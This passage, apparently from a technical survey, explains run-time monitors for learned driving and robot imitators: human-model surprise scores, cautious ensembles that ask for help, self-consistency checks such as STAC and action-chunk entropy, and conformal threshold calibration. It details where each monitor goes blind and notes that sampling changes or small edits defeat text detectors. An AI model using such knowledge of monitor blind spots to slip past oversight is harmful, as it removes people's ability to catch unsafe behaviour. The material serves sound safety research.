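The check compares the imitator with a human model, and both may be wrong in the same way. Suppose the recordings contain few pedestrians in dark clothing at night. If the two models have similar networks and were trained on the same data, both may treat such a scene as a clear junction. The imitator then drives on, and the human model gives this action a score of only 0.05 nats, so the check misses the error. The check detects fewer of the imitator's errors the more closely the two models resemble each other.

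In the Maia family, versions trained on neighboring bands of players agreed on the most likely move in up to 79 percent of positions, but each matched real players in only about half. So in at least a quarter of positions, the two versions that agreed most often both chose a move that the person did not play. This figure overstates the problem, because even two perfect models would agree on the most common move when many people would play something else. Still, agreement between two models of people is weak evidence that their predictions are right.

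Training the human model on separate recordings helps with errors that come from chance or from mislabeled data, and in well-covered situations the model loses little by having less data. If the company divides its 9,000 clear junctions equally between the imitator and the human model, an action that nobody took still scores 8.4 nats under the human model, compared with 9.1 before. The loss matters more in rare situations, and dividing the data doesn't fix gaps that affect all of it. The Maia models, for example, learn from games with time trouble filtered out. An imitator trained with the same filter would share that gap, however the builder divided the games. Using different sensors, a different type of network or demonstrators from another city takes more work but removes more of the shared error.

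### Behavior that is too probable

Low surprise can also be a sign of departure. Suppose people stop at one clear junction in twenty, perhaps to let someone out of a side road, but an imitator never stops. Each time it drives on, the action scores 0.05 nats, the lowest score available there, so a threshold on high scores will never flag it. Yet a human driver would pass 100 clear junctions without stopping only about 6 times in 1,000. Similarly, a chess program might always play Maia-3's first choice, which people play 57 percent of the time. If moves were independent, a person would match Maia-3 for 40 moves in a row about once in six billion games.

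A series of actions can be too probable to have come from the demonstrators, like the 100 heads from the biased coin. A single action can't show this, so the check needs a series. Text provides a long series quickly, which may be why this kind of check is most developed there. Language models tend to choose likelier words than people do, and many detectors of machine-written text use this. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) makes small changes to a passage and measures how its probability changes under a language model. The changes usually lower the probability of machine text, because the original was close to a peak, but their effect on human text is less consistent.

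Some situations are more predictable than others, so a raw average of surprise can mislead. In driving, an average of 0.2 nats is normal at clear junctions but would be suspiciously low at floods, where the human average is 1.03. Comparing the surprise of the observed actions with the surprise expected under the human model in the same situations corrects for this. *Spotting LLMs with Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar correction to text. Its score is the text's average surprise under one language model, divided by the average surprise of a second model's predictions under the first. The paper reports detecting more than 90 percent of ChatGPT's texts while wrongly flagging about one human text in 10,000, without training on ChatGPT's output.

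Such detectors are sensitive to how a program picks its words. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors on millions of texts and found that a different sampling method, a penalty on repeated words or deliberate small edits could defeat many of them. An imitator that samples actions at the human rates is not unusually predictable, even if it has other flaws. Adding a lower limit on surprise therefore helps detect imitators that always take the most likely action, but is of little use for others.

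### Several human models, and asking for help when they disagree

The smoothed model gives every action at a flood a probability of 1/3 because it averages over many possibilities, such as everyone stopping or everyone reversing. Averaging hides the differences between these possibilities, but a builder can use those differences by keeping the possibilities separate. Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda designed an imitator on this principle in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), which Cohen and colleagues recommend as a replacement for the ordinary human model.

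The imitator ranks its candidate models of the demonstrators by weight, which is how plausible each one is given the data. It keeps a candidate if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that candidate and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the builder chooses. The imitator then assigns each action the lowest probability that any remaining candidate gives it. These values usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

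With two remaining candidates, the driving example might look like this:

| Situation | Source of the probability | Drive on | Stop | Reverse | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear junction | Candidate A | 0.95 | 0.0499 | 0.0001 | |
| | Candidate B | 0.94 | 0.0599 | 0.0001 | |
| | Lowest value | 0.94 | 0.0499 | 0.0001 | **0.01** |
| Flood | Candidate A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | |
| | Candidate B | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | |
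| | Lowest value | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | **0.50** |

At the clear junction, the candidates have plenty of data and their predictions are nearly the same, so the imitator rarely makes a request. At the flood, their predictions differ, and it makes a request half the time.

The guarantee requires the true description of the demonstrators to be among the candidates. If its starting weight is w and the builder sets α below δ × w, then with probability at least 1 − δ the imitator never discards it. As long as it remains, the lowest probability the candidates give an action cannot exceed the true human probability, so the surprise computed from these lowest values is at least as high as the true surprise. A run-time check using them would therefore raise an alarm for any action rarer among people than the threshold allows, in both familiar and unfamiliar situations. Using the lowest values also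 avoids the problem caused by KL divergence not satisfying the triangle inequality, because an agent within a given KL budget of this cautious model is also within that budget of the demonstrators.

A smaller α leads to more requests. If the true description starts with a weight of one in a million and the builder accepts a 1 percent risk of dropping it from the candidates, α has to be below one in a hundred million. The imitator then keeps many implausible candidates, and each can reduce an action's lowest value further. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite sum over an unlimited run, so the probability of asking falls towards zero. The number of requests can still grow without limit. For example, a request probability of 1/√t at step t satisfies the theorem and leads to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

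Someone must also answer each request, and a moving car needs a default action that is safe if no reply comes. A system that may only do what people might do cannot outperform them by unfamiliar means, a limitation Cohen and colleagues acknowledge.

Computing the cautious model exactly is intractable, but driving researchers have tried something similar. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) trained several networks to estimate how probable a planned path would be for an expert driver. Their method, Robust Imitative Planning, scores each possible path under all the networks, and one version picks the path whose lowest score is highest. When the networks disagree strongly, an extended version asks the expert what to do and learns from the answer. In simulated driving, the method recovered from some unfamiliar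 scenes that led single models into overconfident mistakes.

A handful of networks does not provide the guarantee, because it's possible that none of them describes the demonstrators correctly. If they all learn from the same dry-season recordings, they may all treat the flood as a clear junction, and the lowest value any of them gives to driving on is then about 0.95. Ahmed and Begum's five copies of a robot imitator tended to choose the same wrong action, which suggests that this happens in practice. Cohen and colleagues think a group of models may be a step in the right direction. But where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to recommend one without a strong argument that it covers every important possibility the data leave open.

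## Checking the imitator's outputs against one another

A human model needs plenty of demonstrations, and there are hardly any for a flood. Some run-time checks avoid this problem by using no human reference. A *self-consistency check* compares the imitator's outputs with one another, on the assumption that its plans vary widely or keep changing when it is in trouble. The builder needs only the imitator and some successful runs from which to set the threshold.

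Such checks suit a common design for robot imitators, in which the policy outputs a plan of the next H actions instead of a single action. Each plan is a random sample, so two plans made at the same moment may differ. The robot carries out the first k actions, takes a new observation and makes a new plan. If H is 16 and k is 8, successive plans overlap for eight steps. A check can compare several plans made at one moment, or compare an earlier plan with a later one where they overlap.

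### Comparing successive plans

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, introduced STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), which compares earlier plans with later ones:

1. Sample a batch of plans at time t.
2. Sample another batch k steps later, from the new observation.
3. Measure the distance D between the two batches, using only the steps that both cover.
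4. Add D to a running total, and raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

score(t) = D(batch 0, batch k) + D(batch k, batch 2k) + … + D(batch t − k, batch t)

STAC compares batches of plans because two individual plans can differ harmlessly, for example when one passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right. One choice for D is the *maximum mean discrepancy*, which is large when plans resemble others in their own batch more than they resemble those in the other batch.

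*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a thesis that builds on the earlier paper, reports that STAC handled benign novelty well. In one simulated task, two robots had to close boxes whose dimensions differed from those in the demonstrations. STAC flagged 99 percent of the failed rollouts and passed 93 percent of the successful ones. Three scores based on distances between embeddings flagged every rollout, including the successful ones.

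The running total is harder to assess. Agia uses it because slight but persistent wavering adds up, but the total can only grow, and failed rollouts often last longer than successful ones. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) found that such totals detect failures mainly by their length, so the alarm comes late. They instead add up only the most recent scores.

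Sampling so many plans also takes time. Xu and colleagues measured 1.45 seconds per step for STAC when drawing 256 plans at each step. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower times for π0.5, a robot imitator that follows written instructions. The imitator takes 67 milliseconds alone, 77 with the novelty score logpZO, and 224 with STAC. The delay depends heavily on the imitator and the setup, but STAC was the slower check in both studies.

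### When there are several good ways to act

Suppose a van blocks the middle of a wide road. At first, half of the imitator's sampled plans pass it on the left and half on the right. Once the car starts to move left, every plan goes left. The two batches are very different, so D is large even though the car is driving well. Römer and colleagues identify this as STAC's main weakness. Successful runs also contain such moments, which raise the threshold, so D can stay below it when the imitator really is wavering.

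Römer and colleagues instead score the plans sampled at a single moment. The obvious score would be their variance, but variance is also misleading when there are several good ways to act. Here are three imitators facing the van, with steering angles in degrees (negative is left) and entropy computed from cells 2.5 degrees wide:

| Sampled steering angles | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Half at −10, half at +10 | **100** | 0.69 |
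| Spread evenly from −10 to +10 | 33 | **2.08** |
| All at 0, into the van | 0 | 0 |

The first imitator has two clear plans, and the second has no clear plan at all. Variance ranks the first as more uncertain because its two plans are far apart. *Entropy*, the average surprise of the imitator's actions under its own probabilities, ranks the second higher because its samples occupy eight cells instead of two. (Both scores are zero for the imitator that drives into the van.)

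Their score, *action-chunk entropy*, applies this to whole plans. For each future step i, the check divides the space of possible positions into cells and finds the share p(i, c) of sampled plans that fall in each cell c. Then

score = − Σ p(i, c) × ln p(i, c), summed over all steps i and all occupied cells c

Römer and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, which changes only the unit. Each cell's width is a fixed fraction of the range of actions in successful runs. Treating each step separately keeps the number of samples manageable, because a histogram over whole plans would have far too many cells to fill. In their experiments, batches of 30 to 256 plans were enough.

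They compared the two scores on five tasks, three simulated and two on physical robots:

| Task | STAC: failures flagged | STAC: successes passed | Entropy: failures flagged | Entropy: successes passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 9% | 86% | 76% | 54% |
| Stacking blocks | 35% | 96% | 84% | 61% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 49% | 93% | 99% | 43% |
| Folding a rope | 69% | 64% | 100% | 64% |
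| Pushing a chair | 100% | 75% | 100% | 60% |

Entropy detected far more failures in the first three tasks, where there are several good ways to act, but it also stopped about half of the successful runs. On the T-shaped block, both scores had a balanced accuracy of 71 percent. Agia reports more than 90 percent for STAC on the same task. Römer and colleagues took their rollouts from that work, but they replaced the running total with a sum over recent steps and averaged over ten thresholds, which probably explains much of the gap. A builder should therefore expect a published accuracy to hold only for the published way of adding up scores.

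Entropy has a weakness related to STAC's. If the demonstrators varied a lot, a faithful imitator's plans will also vary a lot, even when nothing is wrong. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that this can raise the threshold and cause the check to miss failures.

### An imitator that reverses without hesitation

Both checks measure the imitator's uncertainty, not how far its actions are from human behavior. Either can be high while the other is low.

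Suppose an imitator reverses at clear junctions with probability 0.99, while the demonstrators do so with probability 0.0001. It splits the remaining 0.01 between driving on and stopping in the same ratio as the demonstrators. A programming error that swapped the codes for "drive on" and "reverse" in the training data could produce something close to this. The table compares the imitator's entropy with the average surprise of its actions under the demonstrators' probabilities, both in nats.

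| Imitator and situation | Entropy | Surprise under the demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy at a flood | **1.03** | 1.03 |
| Reverses at 1 clear junction in 100 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Perfect copy at a clear junction | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Reverses at 99 clear junctions in 100 | **0.06** | 9.12 |

The imitator that reverses almost every time has the lowest entropy in the table, so any threshold low enough to flag it would also flag a perfect copy of the demonstrators at every clear junction and every flood. STAC also misses it, because the earlier and later plans all agree on reversing and D stays close to zero. Neither check raises an alarm, even though in 100,000 situations this imitator reverses at about 89,100 clear junctions, where human drivers would reverse at 9.

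An alarm for unusually *low* entropy would not solve the problem, because entropy depends on the probabilities but not on which actions they belong to. An imitator that drives on 99 percent of the time, with the other two probabilities unchanged, also scores 0.06. Telling the two imitators apart requires some information about which action is right, which a human model provides. The difference between the two columns is the KL divergence of the imitator from the demonstrators, 9.06 nats in the last row, but a self-consistency check has access only to the first column.

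The imitator that reverses at one clear junction in a hundred is hard to detect for a different reason. Its entropy is only 0.05 nats higher than a perfect copy's, and with 32 sampled actions, chance alone typically moves the estimate by about 0.11 nats.

These checks are still useful when hesitation and departure occur together. An imitator's plans may well vary widely in an unfamiliar situation because the demonstrations didn't clearly show what to do there. But only some imitators tend to do this, so the builder has to test for it. When Liu and colleagues ran π0, an earlier relative of π0.5, on ten simulated household tasks, STAC's balanced accuracy was 57.8 percent, little better than guessing. RND, a novelty score, reached 87.4 percent on the same rollouts.

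### Erratic failures and consistent ones

Agia's thesis divides an imitator's failures into two kinds. In an *erratic* failure, the plans keep changing, and the robot may knock something over as it switches between them. In a *task-progression* failure, the plans are consistent but the robot gets no closer to finishing. It may stall, drift away or put an object in the wrong place without hesitating. In tests that produced mostly task-progression failures, STAC detected only 44 percent of them.

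To cover the rest, Agia adds a vision-language model. It receives the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and classifies the run as fine or failing. When GPT-4o received only a single image from each run of the box-closing task, it classified every run as a failure. With video, it passed 91 percent of the successful runs and flagged 77 percent of the failed ones.

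An alarm from either monitor stops the robot. Together they detected 93 percent of failures in the tests where STAC had performed poorly, and the false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. On a physical robot that pushed a chair under a table, they flagged all ten failed runs and one of the ten successful ones. Twenty runs are too few to estimate the rates precisely, but the result is consistent with the simulations.

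The video monitor is slow. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, though newer models may be faster. Agia argues that speed matters less here because a stalled robot seldom needs to be stopped at once. That is reasonable for a robot arm beside a table, but a car that reverses confidently at 1.5 meters per second travels 21 meters in 14 seconds.

Some non-human behavior also makes good progress. An imitator that fails to stop for 99 percent of pedestrians has consistent plans and reaches its destination sooner than a human driver would. STAC has no inconsistency to detect, and a monitor that judges progress may not flag the behavior unless its instructions mention pedestrians. Agia notes that the two kinds of failure may not cover every case. This one is harder still because the imitator succeeds if success is measured by reaching the destination.

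### Learning which hesitation matters

Another option is to train a detector on past failures. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, compute two numbers from the plans that the imitator produces anyway. The first is the average squared difference between successive plans where they overlap. With n as the number of values in each action (such as joint positions),

consistency error = Σ ‖earlier action − later action‖² / ((H − k) × n), summed over the H − k shared steps

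The second is the overall size of the latest plan:

magnitude = √(Σ ‖action‖²), summed over its H actions

Large values suggest abrupt corrections, which often precede a failure. A small neural network with about 24,000 parameters takes as input both numbers, the share of the time limit that has passed, and an encoding of the task description. It outputs a probability of failure, and the check raises an alarm when the highest probability so far passes a threshold. ActProbe needs no extra plans, so each call takes only about 3 milliseconds.

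ActProbe takes only actions as input, but it is not purely a self-consistency check because it also learns from labeled outcomes. Huang and colleagues trained it on up to 50 rollouts per task, labeling every step with its rollout's success or failure. The network can therefore learn which patterns of hesitation tend to precede failure and which are harmless. This training requires letting the imitator fail many times, which is practical in a simulator but not on a public road.

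Training on the labels improved failure detection somewhat. Huang and colleagues scored the first quarter of each π0.5 rollout in simulated kitchens and measured the AUROC, here the probability that a failed rollout scores higher than a successful one. Comparing resampled plans, which requires no training, reached 61.1 percent on tasks ActProbe had trained on and 68.4 percent on new ones. ActProbe reached 69.7 and 72.1 percent. FIPER, which combines action-chunk entropy with a novelty score and needs no examples of failure, came close at 67.0 and 71.0 percent.

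Its results on a physical robot were weak. Huang and colleagues applied the version trained in simulation, with its threshold unchanged, to 24 runs in which a humanoid robot picked up a pear or a milk carton. It gave the right answer in 11, compared with 5 for a detector that reads the imitator's internal state and 1 for a single-sample version of STAC. But the better of two trivial detectors, one that always raises the alarm and one that never does, would have been right in at least 12. The change from a simulated arm to a real humanoid was probably too large for a threshold set in simulation.

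More labels would not help ActProbe recognize the imitator that reverses at clear junctions. The magnitude discards the direction of movement, so plans to reverse and to drive forward at 2 meters per second have the same magnitude. The consistency error is close to zero for both. If everything else is equal, the network receives the same inputs in both cases and must give the same output.

Liu and colleagues point out that a run can look normal while the proposed action is about to ruin it. Their own detector, ReAP, first learns from labeled rollouts to rate the risk in a camera image. A second network then predicts how much the proposed actions would increase or reduce that risk, so ReAP can sound an alarm before the robot moves. On π0, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 86.5 percent, about the same as RND's. On another imitator, OpenVLA, ReAP was less accurate than FIPER (77.0 percent against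 80.8), but its average alarm came a third of the way through a failed run, compared with four fifths for FIPER. These averages count a missed failure as an alarm at the very end of the run.

A detector of this kind could learn to flag reversing at a clear junction only if the reversals in its training data ended badly. The labels record whether the run succeeded, not whether a person would have acted that way. If most of the reversals happened on empty roads and the car still reached its destination, the detector would learn that reversing is safe.

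## Setting alarm thresholds and combining the checks

Each check produces a score, and the builder must choose how high a score triggers an alarm. The driving example used thresholds of 5 nats for novelty and 4 nats for actions, which were easy to choose because its table gives the exact frequencies. Without such a table, a builder can set the threshold using scores from successful runs. The usual method is *conformal calibration*, which provably limits the false-alarm rate.

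### A constant threshold

Suppose the builder will accept a false alarm in at most a share α of normal runs. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Collect M successful rollouts that played no part in training the score.
2. Record the highest score that each rollout reached at any step.
3. Sort these M numbers from lowest to highest and take the one at position (M + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold.
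4. At run time, raise an alarm when the score exceeds the threshold.

With 19 rollouts and α = 0.05, the position is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. If a new successful rollout comes from the same process as those 19, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new one exceeds the threshold at most one time in 20. The argument works for any score and any distribution of scores. It requires only *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the order of the rollouts would not change their joint probability.

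With M rollouts, the lowest possible cap is 1/(M + 1), so a cap of 5 percent requires at least 19 rollouts. Xu and colleagues aimed for 5 percent but had as few as 12 rollouts for part of the calculation on the physical robot, which allows a cap no lower than 7.7 percent.

The cap also applies only to the false-alarm rate averaged over all the calibration sets the builder might have collected. In about 14 percent of cases (0.9 to the power 19), all 19 rollouts score below the level that one normal run in ten exceeds, so the actual false-alarm rate is above 10 percent. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) reduces this dependence on luck by averaging thresholds computed from 32 random halves of the calibration data.

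### A threshold that changes during the run

Scores often rise and fall in a regular pattern. If a novelty score is usually near 2 while a robot reaches for a cup and near 10 while it grasps it, a constant threshold of 12 will miss a score of 8 during the reach. Xu and colleagues and Römer and colleagues therefore also use a *band*, which follows the normal pattern. In outline, the builder splits the successful rollouts into two groups. The first group gives the mean score μ(t) at each step t and an allowance s(t), which can be larger at steps where normal scores vary more. Each rollout i in the second group then gives one number:

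R(i) = the largest value of (score at t − μ(t)) / s(t) over all steps t

Conformal calibration of these numbers gives a constant k, and the threshold is

threshold(t) = μ(t) + k × s(t)

The cap still covers the entire run, because each rollout contributes only its single worst step.

A simpler method sets each step's threshold using only the scores at that step, but it no longer caps the false-alarm rate for a whole run. If normal runs had 50 independent steps, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, 92 percent of them would trigger at least one. Scores at neighboring steps are usually similar, so the real figure is lower, but nothing guarantees how much lower.

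When Xu and colleagues replaced STAC's constant threshold with a band, its alarms came earlier in all eight simulated settings, but its accuracy rose in five and fell in three. Earlier alarms aren't necessarily an improvement, since a check that flagged everything would raise them soonest. A changing threshold also assumes that successful runs follow the same timetable. Römer and colleagues point out that a robot that grasps an object on the second attempt may trigger an alarm because it is behind schedule. A car journey has no timetable, so a constant threshold suits it better.

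### What the cap leaves open

Conformal calibration gives no guarantee about how many departures the check will detect. A score drawn at random once per run would satisfy the 5 percent cap on false alarms, but it would flag only 5 percent of departures.

The cap can even remove alarms that the builder wants. Suppose a company calibrates the human model's action score on a large number of human trips, each with 100 situations. In about 1 percent of trips, the highest score is 9.21 nats, because the driver reverses at a clear junction or in front of a pedestrian. In another 9 percent, it is 4.61, because the driver drives on despite a pedestrian. A cap of 5 percent sets the threshold at exactly 4.61. Only higher scores trigger an alarm, so the check misses every car that drives on despite a pedestrian. A cap of 15 percent lowers the threshold to 3.00, and the check then catches these cars.

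The company should set the threshold for action deviation using human-driven trips that neither the imitator nor the human model learned from. Xu and colleagues and Römer and colleagues instead calibrate on the imitator's own successful rollouts, which makes sense for predicting failure. But an imitator that reverses at one clear junction in a hundred does so at least once in about 60 percent of trips. If it still reaches its destination, those trips count as successes and the threshold becomes 9.21, the highest score in the example, so the check never raises an alarm.

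### When conditions change

In the towel experiments of Xu and colleagues, thresholds set on ordinary runs to cap false alarms at 5 percent sometimes flagged almost all of the successful rollouts once the task had changed. The same kind of threshold worked well in simulation after the camera bump.

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), which applies the method to a quite different problem, shows that if the new runs differ from the calibration runs by a total variation of ρ, the cap rises from α to at most α + ρ. For example, if one trip in ten starts to include a flood and the others stay the same, ρ is at most 0.1, so a cap of 5 percent rises to at most 15 percent. If every run has an unfamiliar towel, ρ may be close to 1, and the cap is then too high to be useful.

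Less visible changes matter too, and *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* lists worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operator behavior. Updating the imitator can also invalidate the cap. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this problem for groups of controlled machines, where adjusting the safety margins changes how the machines act and therefore the scores.

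*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) explains that raising the threshold preserves the cap if the builder can bound the change in advance. But a higher threshold misses more departures, and few builders will know the bound. Some thresholds carry over without adjustment. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) found that successful robot runs had similar scores on new tasks and on the tasks used for calibration. This result covers only one detector, so a builder has to repeat the comparison for each new detector and setting.

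### Adding up evidence

A check can detect the imitator that drives on in 5 percent of its encounters with pedestrians, where people do so in 1 percent, only by keeping a running total of the evidence. The total grows by about 0.041 nats per encounter, so it takes about 110 encounters to reach odds of 100 to 1 (4.61 nats), by which time the car has driven on five or six times.

If the car drives as people do and the encounters are independent, an alarm set to go off when this total reaches odds of 100 to 1 has at most a 1 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the car keeps driving. Encounters with ten pedestrians at the same badly lit crossing are not independent, though, so they provide less evidence than ten independent encounters would.

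The calculation requires guessing how often the imitator drives on. If the imitator actually drives on in 2 percent of its encounters with pedestrians, a test designed for 5 percent loses about 0.008 nats of evidence per encounter and will probably never raise an alarm. A test designed for 2 percent gains 0.004 nats per encounter and needs about 1,180 encounters to raise an alarm. A builder can run several tests at once, each designed for a different rate, or estimate the imitator's rates from its logs.

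A long record of normal driving can also delay the detection of a new fault. While the car drives as people do, the total falls by about 0.025 nats per encounter, so after 1,000 encounters it is near −25. If a software update then gives the imitator its 5 percent habit, the check needs about 700 more encounters to detect it. Resetting the total to zero whenever it becomes negative solves this, but each reset creates another opportunity for a false alarm, so the 1 percent cap no longer applies. The builder then has to measure how often human driving triggers the alarm.

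### Single steps, windows and totals

A check can also count only the most recent steps, using a *sliding window*. For example, it might raise an alarm when the car drives on at three or more of the last ten pedestrians. Human drivers reach that count in about one in 8,800 sets of ten. An imitator that drives on at half of pedestrians reaches it in 95 percent of sets, so the window catches it almost at once. An imitator that drives on at 5 percent of pedestrians reaches it in only about one set in 87. A window therefore detects large, sudden departures well, but small and persistent ones need a long-running total.

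When Römer and colleagues compared the options on robots, checks that used only the current step flagged most of the successful rollouts, because one odd image or uncertain plan was enough to trigger an alarm. Summing the scores over a window flagged many fewer of them and delayed the alarms only slightly. Summing over the entire run could be more accurate still, but the alarms came much later.

That last result depends on the comparison's constant threshold, which a growing total will cross if the run is long enough. A threshold that changes with time largely removes the effect of length, because it compares the total with normal totals at the same step. The best version of the paper's own system used windows of 25 and 50 steps, but no chair-pushing run lasted more than 22, so on that task the windows were totals over the entire run.

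### Two scores in FIPER

That system, FIPER, raises an alarm only when a novelty score and an action score both exceed their thresholds. The novelty score is random network distillation, computed on the output of the imitator's image encoder. The action score is action-chunk entropy, which measures how scattered the imitator's sampled plans are.

Römer and colleagues calibrated FIPER on 50 successful rollouts for each of three simulated tasks and 10 for each of two physical-robot tasks. In most of the test rollouts they altered the task, for example by changing the size of the blocks, the starting position of the chair or the way the rope bends. The last three columns give balanced accuracy, averaged over ten nominal caps from 1 to 10 percent.

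| Task | Test rollouts | Altered | Novelty alone | Entropy alone | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 400 | 300 | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Stacking blocks | 800 | 600 | 70% | 73% | 73% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 300 | 150 | 55% | 71% | 71% |
| Folding a rope | 20 | 20 | 72% | 82% | 85% |
| Pushing a chair | 20 | 20 | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| **Average** | | | **67%** | **74%** | **78%** |

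The combination has the best average, but nearly all of its advantage over entropy alone comes from the chair task, which had only 20 rollouts. On the three simulated tasks, which make up 1,500 of the 1,540 rollouts, requiring both alarms gained at most one percentage point. Römer and colleagues also chose each method's window and type of threshold using results from these same tasks. All the methods benefited from this tuning, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

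To test whether the scores respond to failure or only to novelty, the FIPER paper sorted the rollouts into four groups: successes and failures in the original setting, and successes and failures in the altered one. A pure novelty detector would score successes in the altered setting higher than failures in the original one. Both of FIPER's scores were higher on average for the original-setting failures, and the gap was clearer than with the rival scores tested. This is good evidence that the scores can separate harmless changes from failures. It is weaker evidence that they detect failures in familiar situations, since a robot that starts in the original setting may have reached an unfamiliar situation by the time it fails.

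### Requiring both alarms or accepting either

Römer and colleagues also tested the opposite rule, which raises an alarm when either score is too high. The averages over the five tasks were:

| Threshold | Both: failures flagged | Both: successes passed | Either: failures flagged | Either: successes passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 59% | 87% | 93% | 43% |
| Band | 72% | 84% | 98% | 18% |
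| Set separately at each step | 91% | 65% | 100% | 5% |

FIPER's main results use the thresholds in the last row, which have no cap on false alarms. Even with these thresholds, a rule that stopped rollouts only when both alarms fired would stop about a third of the successful ones, and a rule that needed just one alarm would stop nearly all of them.

In theory, requiring both alarms keeps the false-alarm rate within the cap for either score alone, because both scores must raise a false alarm at once. If either alarm is enough, the two caps add up. The caps in these tests averaged 5.5 percent, so the false-alarm rate should have been at most 5.5 percent when both alarms were required and 11 percent when either was enough. With constant thresholds, the actual rates were 13 and 57 percent. Römer and colleagues attribute the excess to the altered settings, and suspect that training the novelty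 network on the calibration rollouts also contributed. A network tends to have smaller errors on its own training data than on new runs, which makes the threshold too low.

A builder who wants to act on an alarm from either of two checks and keep the overall false alarm rate within 5 percent can cap each check at 2.5 percent, which takes at least 39 calibration runs. With four checks, each cap falls to 1.25 percent and the minimum rises to 79 runs. Calibrating the combination directly is usually better. The builder divides each check's score by a typical high value from separate runs, takes the largest result at every step, and calibrates that as a single score. The full 5 percent cap then applies to the combined check.

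Here is how the two rules work in the driving example, with the exact human frequencies and thresholds of 5 nats for novelty and 4 for actions:

| Situation and action | Novelty alarm | Action alarm | Both required | Either accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear junction, reverse | no | yes | **no** | yes |
| Pedestrian, drive on | no | yes | **no** | yes |
| Flood, stop | yes | no | no | **yes** |
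| Flood, accelerate hard | yes | yes | yes | yes |

FIPER requires both alarms in order to avoid nuisance alarms like the one at the flood. But this rule also misses every non-human action in a familiar situation, however extreme. In 100,000 situations, the imitator that reverses at one clear junction in a hundred does so about 900 times, and the rule flags none of them. Accepting either alarm flags all 900, along with the 99 times the car drives on at a pedestrian and the 100 floods.

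Accepting either alarm helps only if one of the scores compares the action with what people do, and action-chunk entropy does not. An imitator that reverses confidently at a clear junction would trigger neither of FIPER's two alarms, so no rule for combining them would catch it. Requiring both alarms is the wrong choice for detecting departures from human behavior, even though it had the higher balanced accuracy on these robots.

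### Rules for letting the imitator act

Researchers who train an imitator with a demonstrator on hand face a similar choice about which of the two should be in control at each moment. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, introduced SafeDAgger, a variant of DAgger that decides by *discrepancy*, the squared distance between the imitator's action and the demonstrator's. The imitator may drive only while the discrepancy is small. Since constant questions would exhaust a human driver, a second network learns to predict from the camera image whether the discrepancy will be too large, and the demonstrator takes over when the network predicts that it will be.

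This second network can also work after training, with no demonstrator to compare against. It can learn that the imitator regularly goes wrong in some familiar situation, which a novelty check cannot. However, if the imitator reverses at one clear junction in a hundred, a prediction made before it chooses an action cannot identify which one. Zhang and Cho also measured only the steering angle, not the brake. By that measure, a car that steers straight at a pedestrian without braking matches a driver who steers straight and stops.

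Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, added a second condition. They trained several copies of the imitator and called the variance of their actions *doubt*. The imitator may act only if

doubt ≤ χ and discrepancy ≤ τ

where χ and τ are limits that the builder sets. FIPER also joins its two conditions with "and", but the effect is the opposite. In FIPER, both scores must be high to stop the imitator. In EnsembleDAgger, both must be low to let it continue, so either one can stop it.

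Menda and colleagues tested the conditions separately on a simulated pendulum and a simulated running robot, with programs as the demonstrators. With the discrepancy limit alone, the imitator was sometimes in control in dangerous, unfamiliar states because its action happened to match the demonstrator's. The doubt limit alone kept the imitator near the demonstrated states and gave better imitators for the same loss of performance during training. But it permitted arbitrarily large deviations in familiar states, as with the car that reverses at a clear junction. Using both limits always made training safer, but it improved the final imitator slightly in one of the five settings and showed no clear gain in the others.

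An unnecessary alarm has different consequences in the two systems. During training, it takes a moment of the demonstrator's time and produces a useful new example. When a robot is at work, it interrupts the task with no benefit. Römer and colleagues partly accept this reasoning, but recommend the either-alarm rule where a failure could injure someone.

### Using novelty to decide when to trust the human model

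After release, there is no demonstrator to supply the correct action, and a human model has to take that role. But its scores are unreliable where it has few recordings. A third design therefore gives novelty a different job, which is to decide whether the human model's score counts:

1. If novelty is below its threshold, compute the action's surprise under the human model, and block the action if the surprise is too high.
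2. If novelty is above its threshold, ignore the human model and switch to a response that is safe whatever the imitator proposes, such as slowing down or asking for help.

With the same thresholds, this design reacts in the same cases as accepting either alarm, but its reaction depends on which check raised the alarm. In the 100,000 situations above, it blocks about 1,000 actions, nearly all of them reversals, and slows the car at 100 floods. A builder can cap unnecessary slowdowns and unnecessary blocks separately, and allow many more slowdowns. An overconfident human model also can't cause a sensible action to be blocked at a flood, because the design doesn't use the model's score there.

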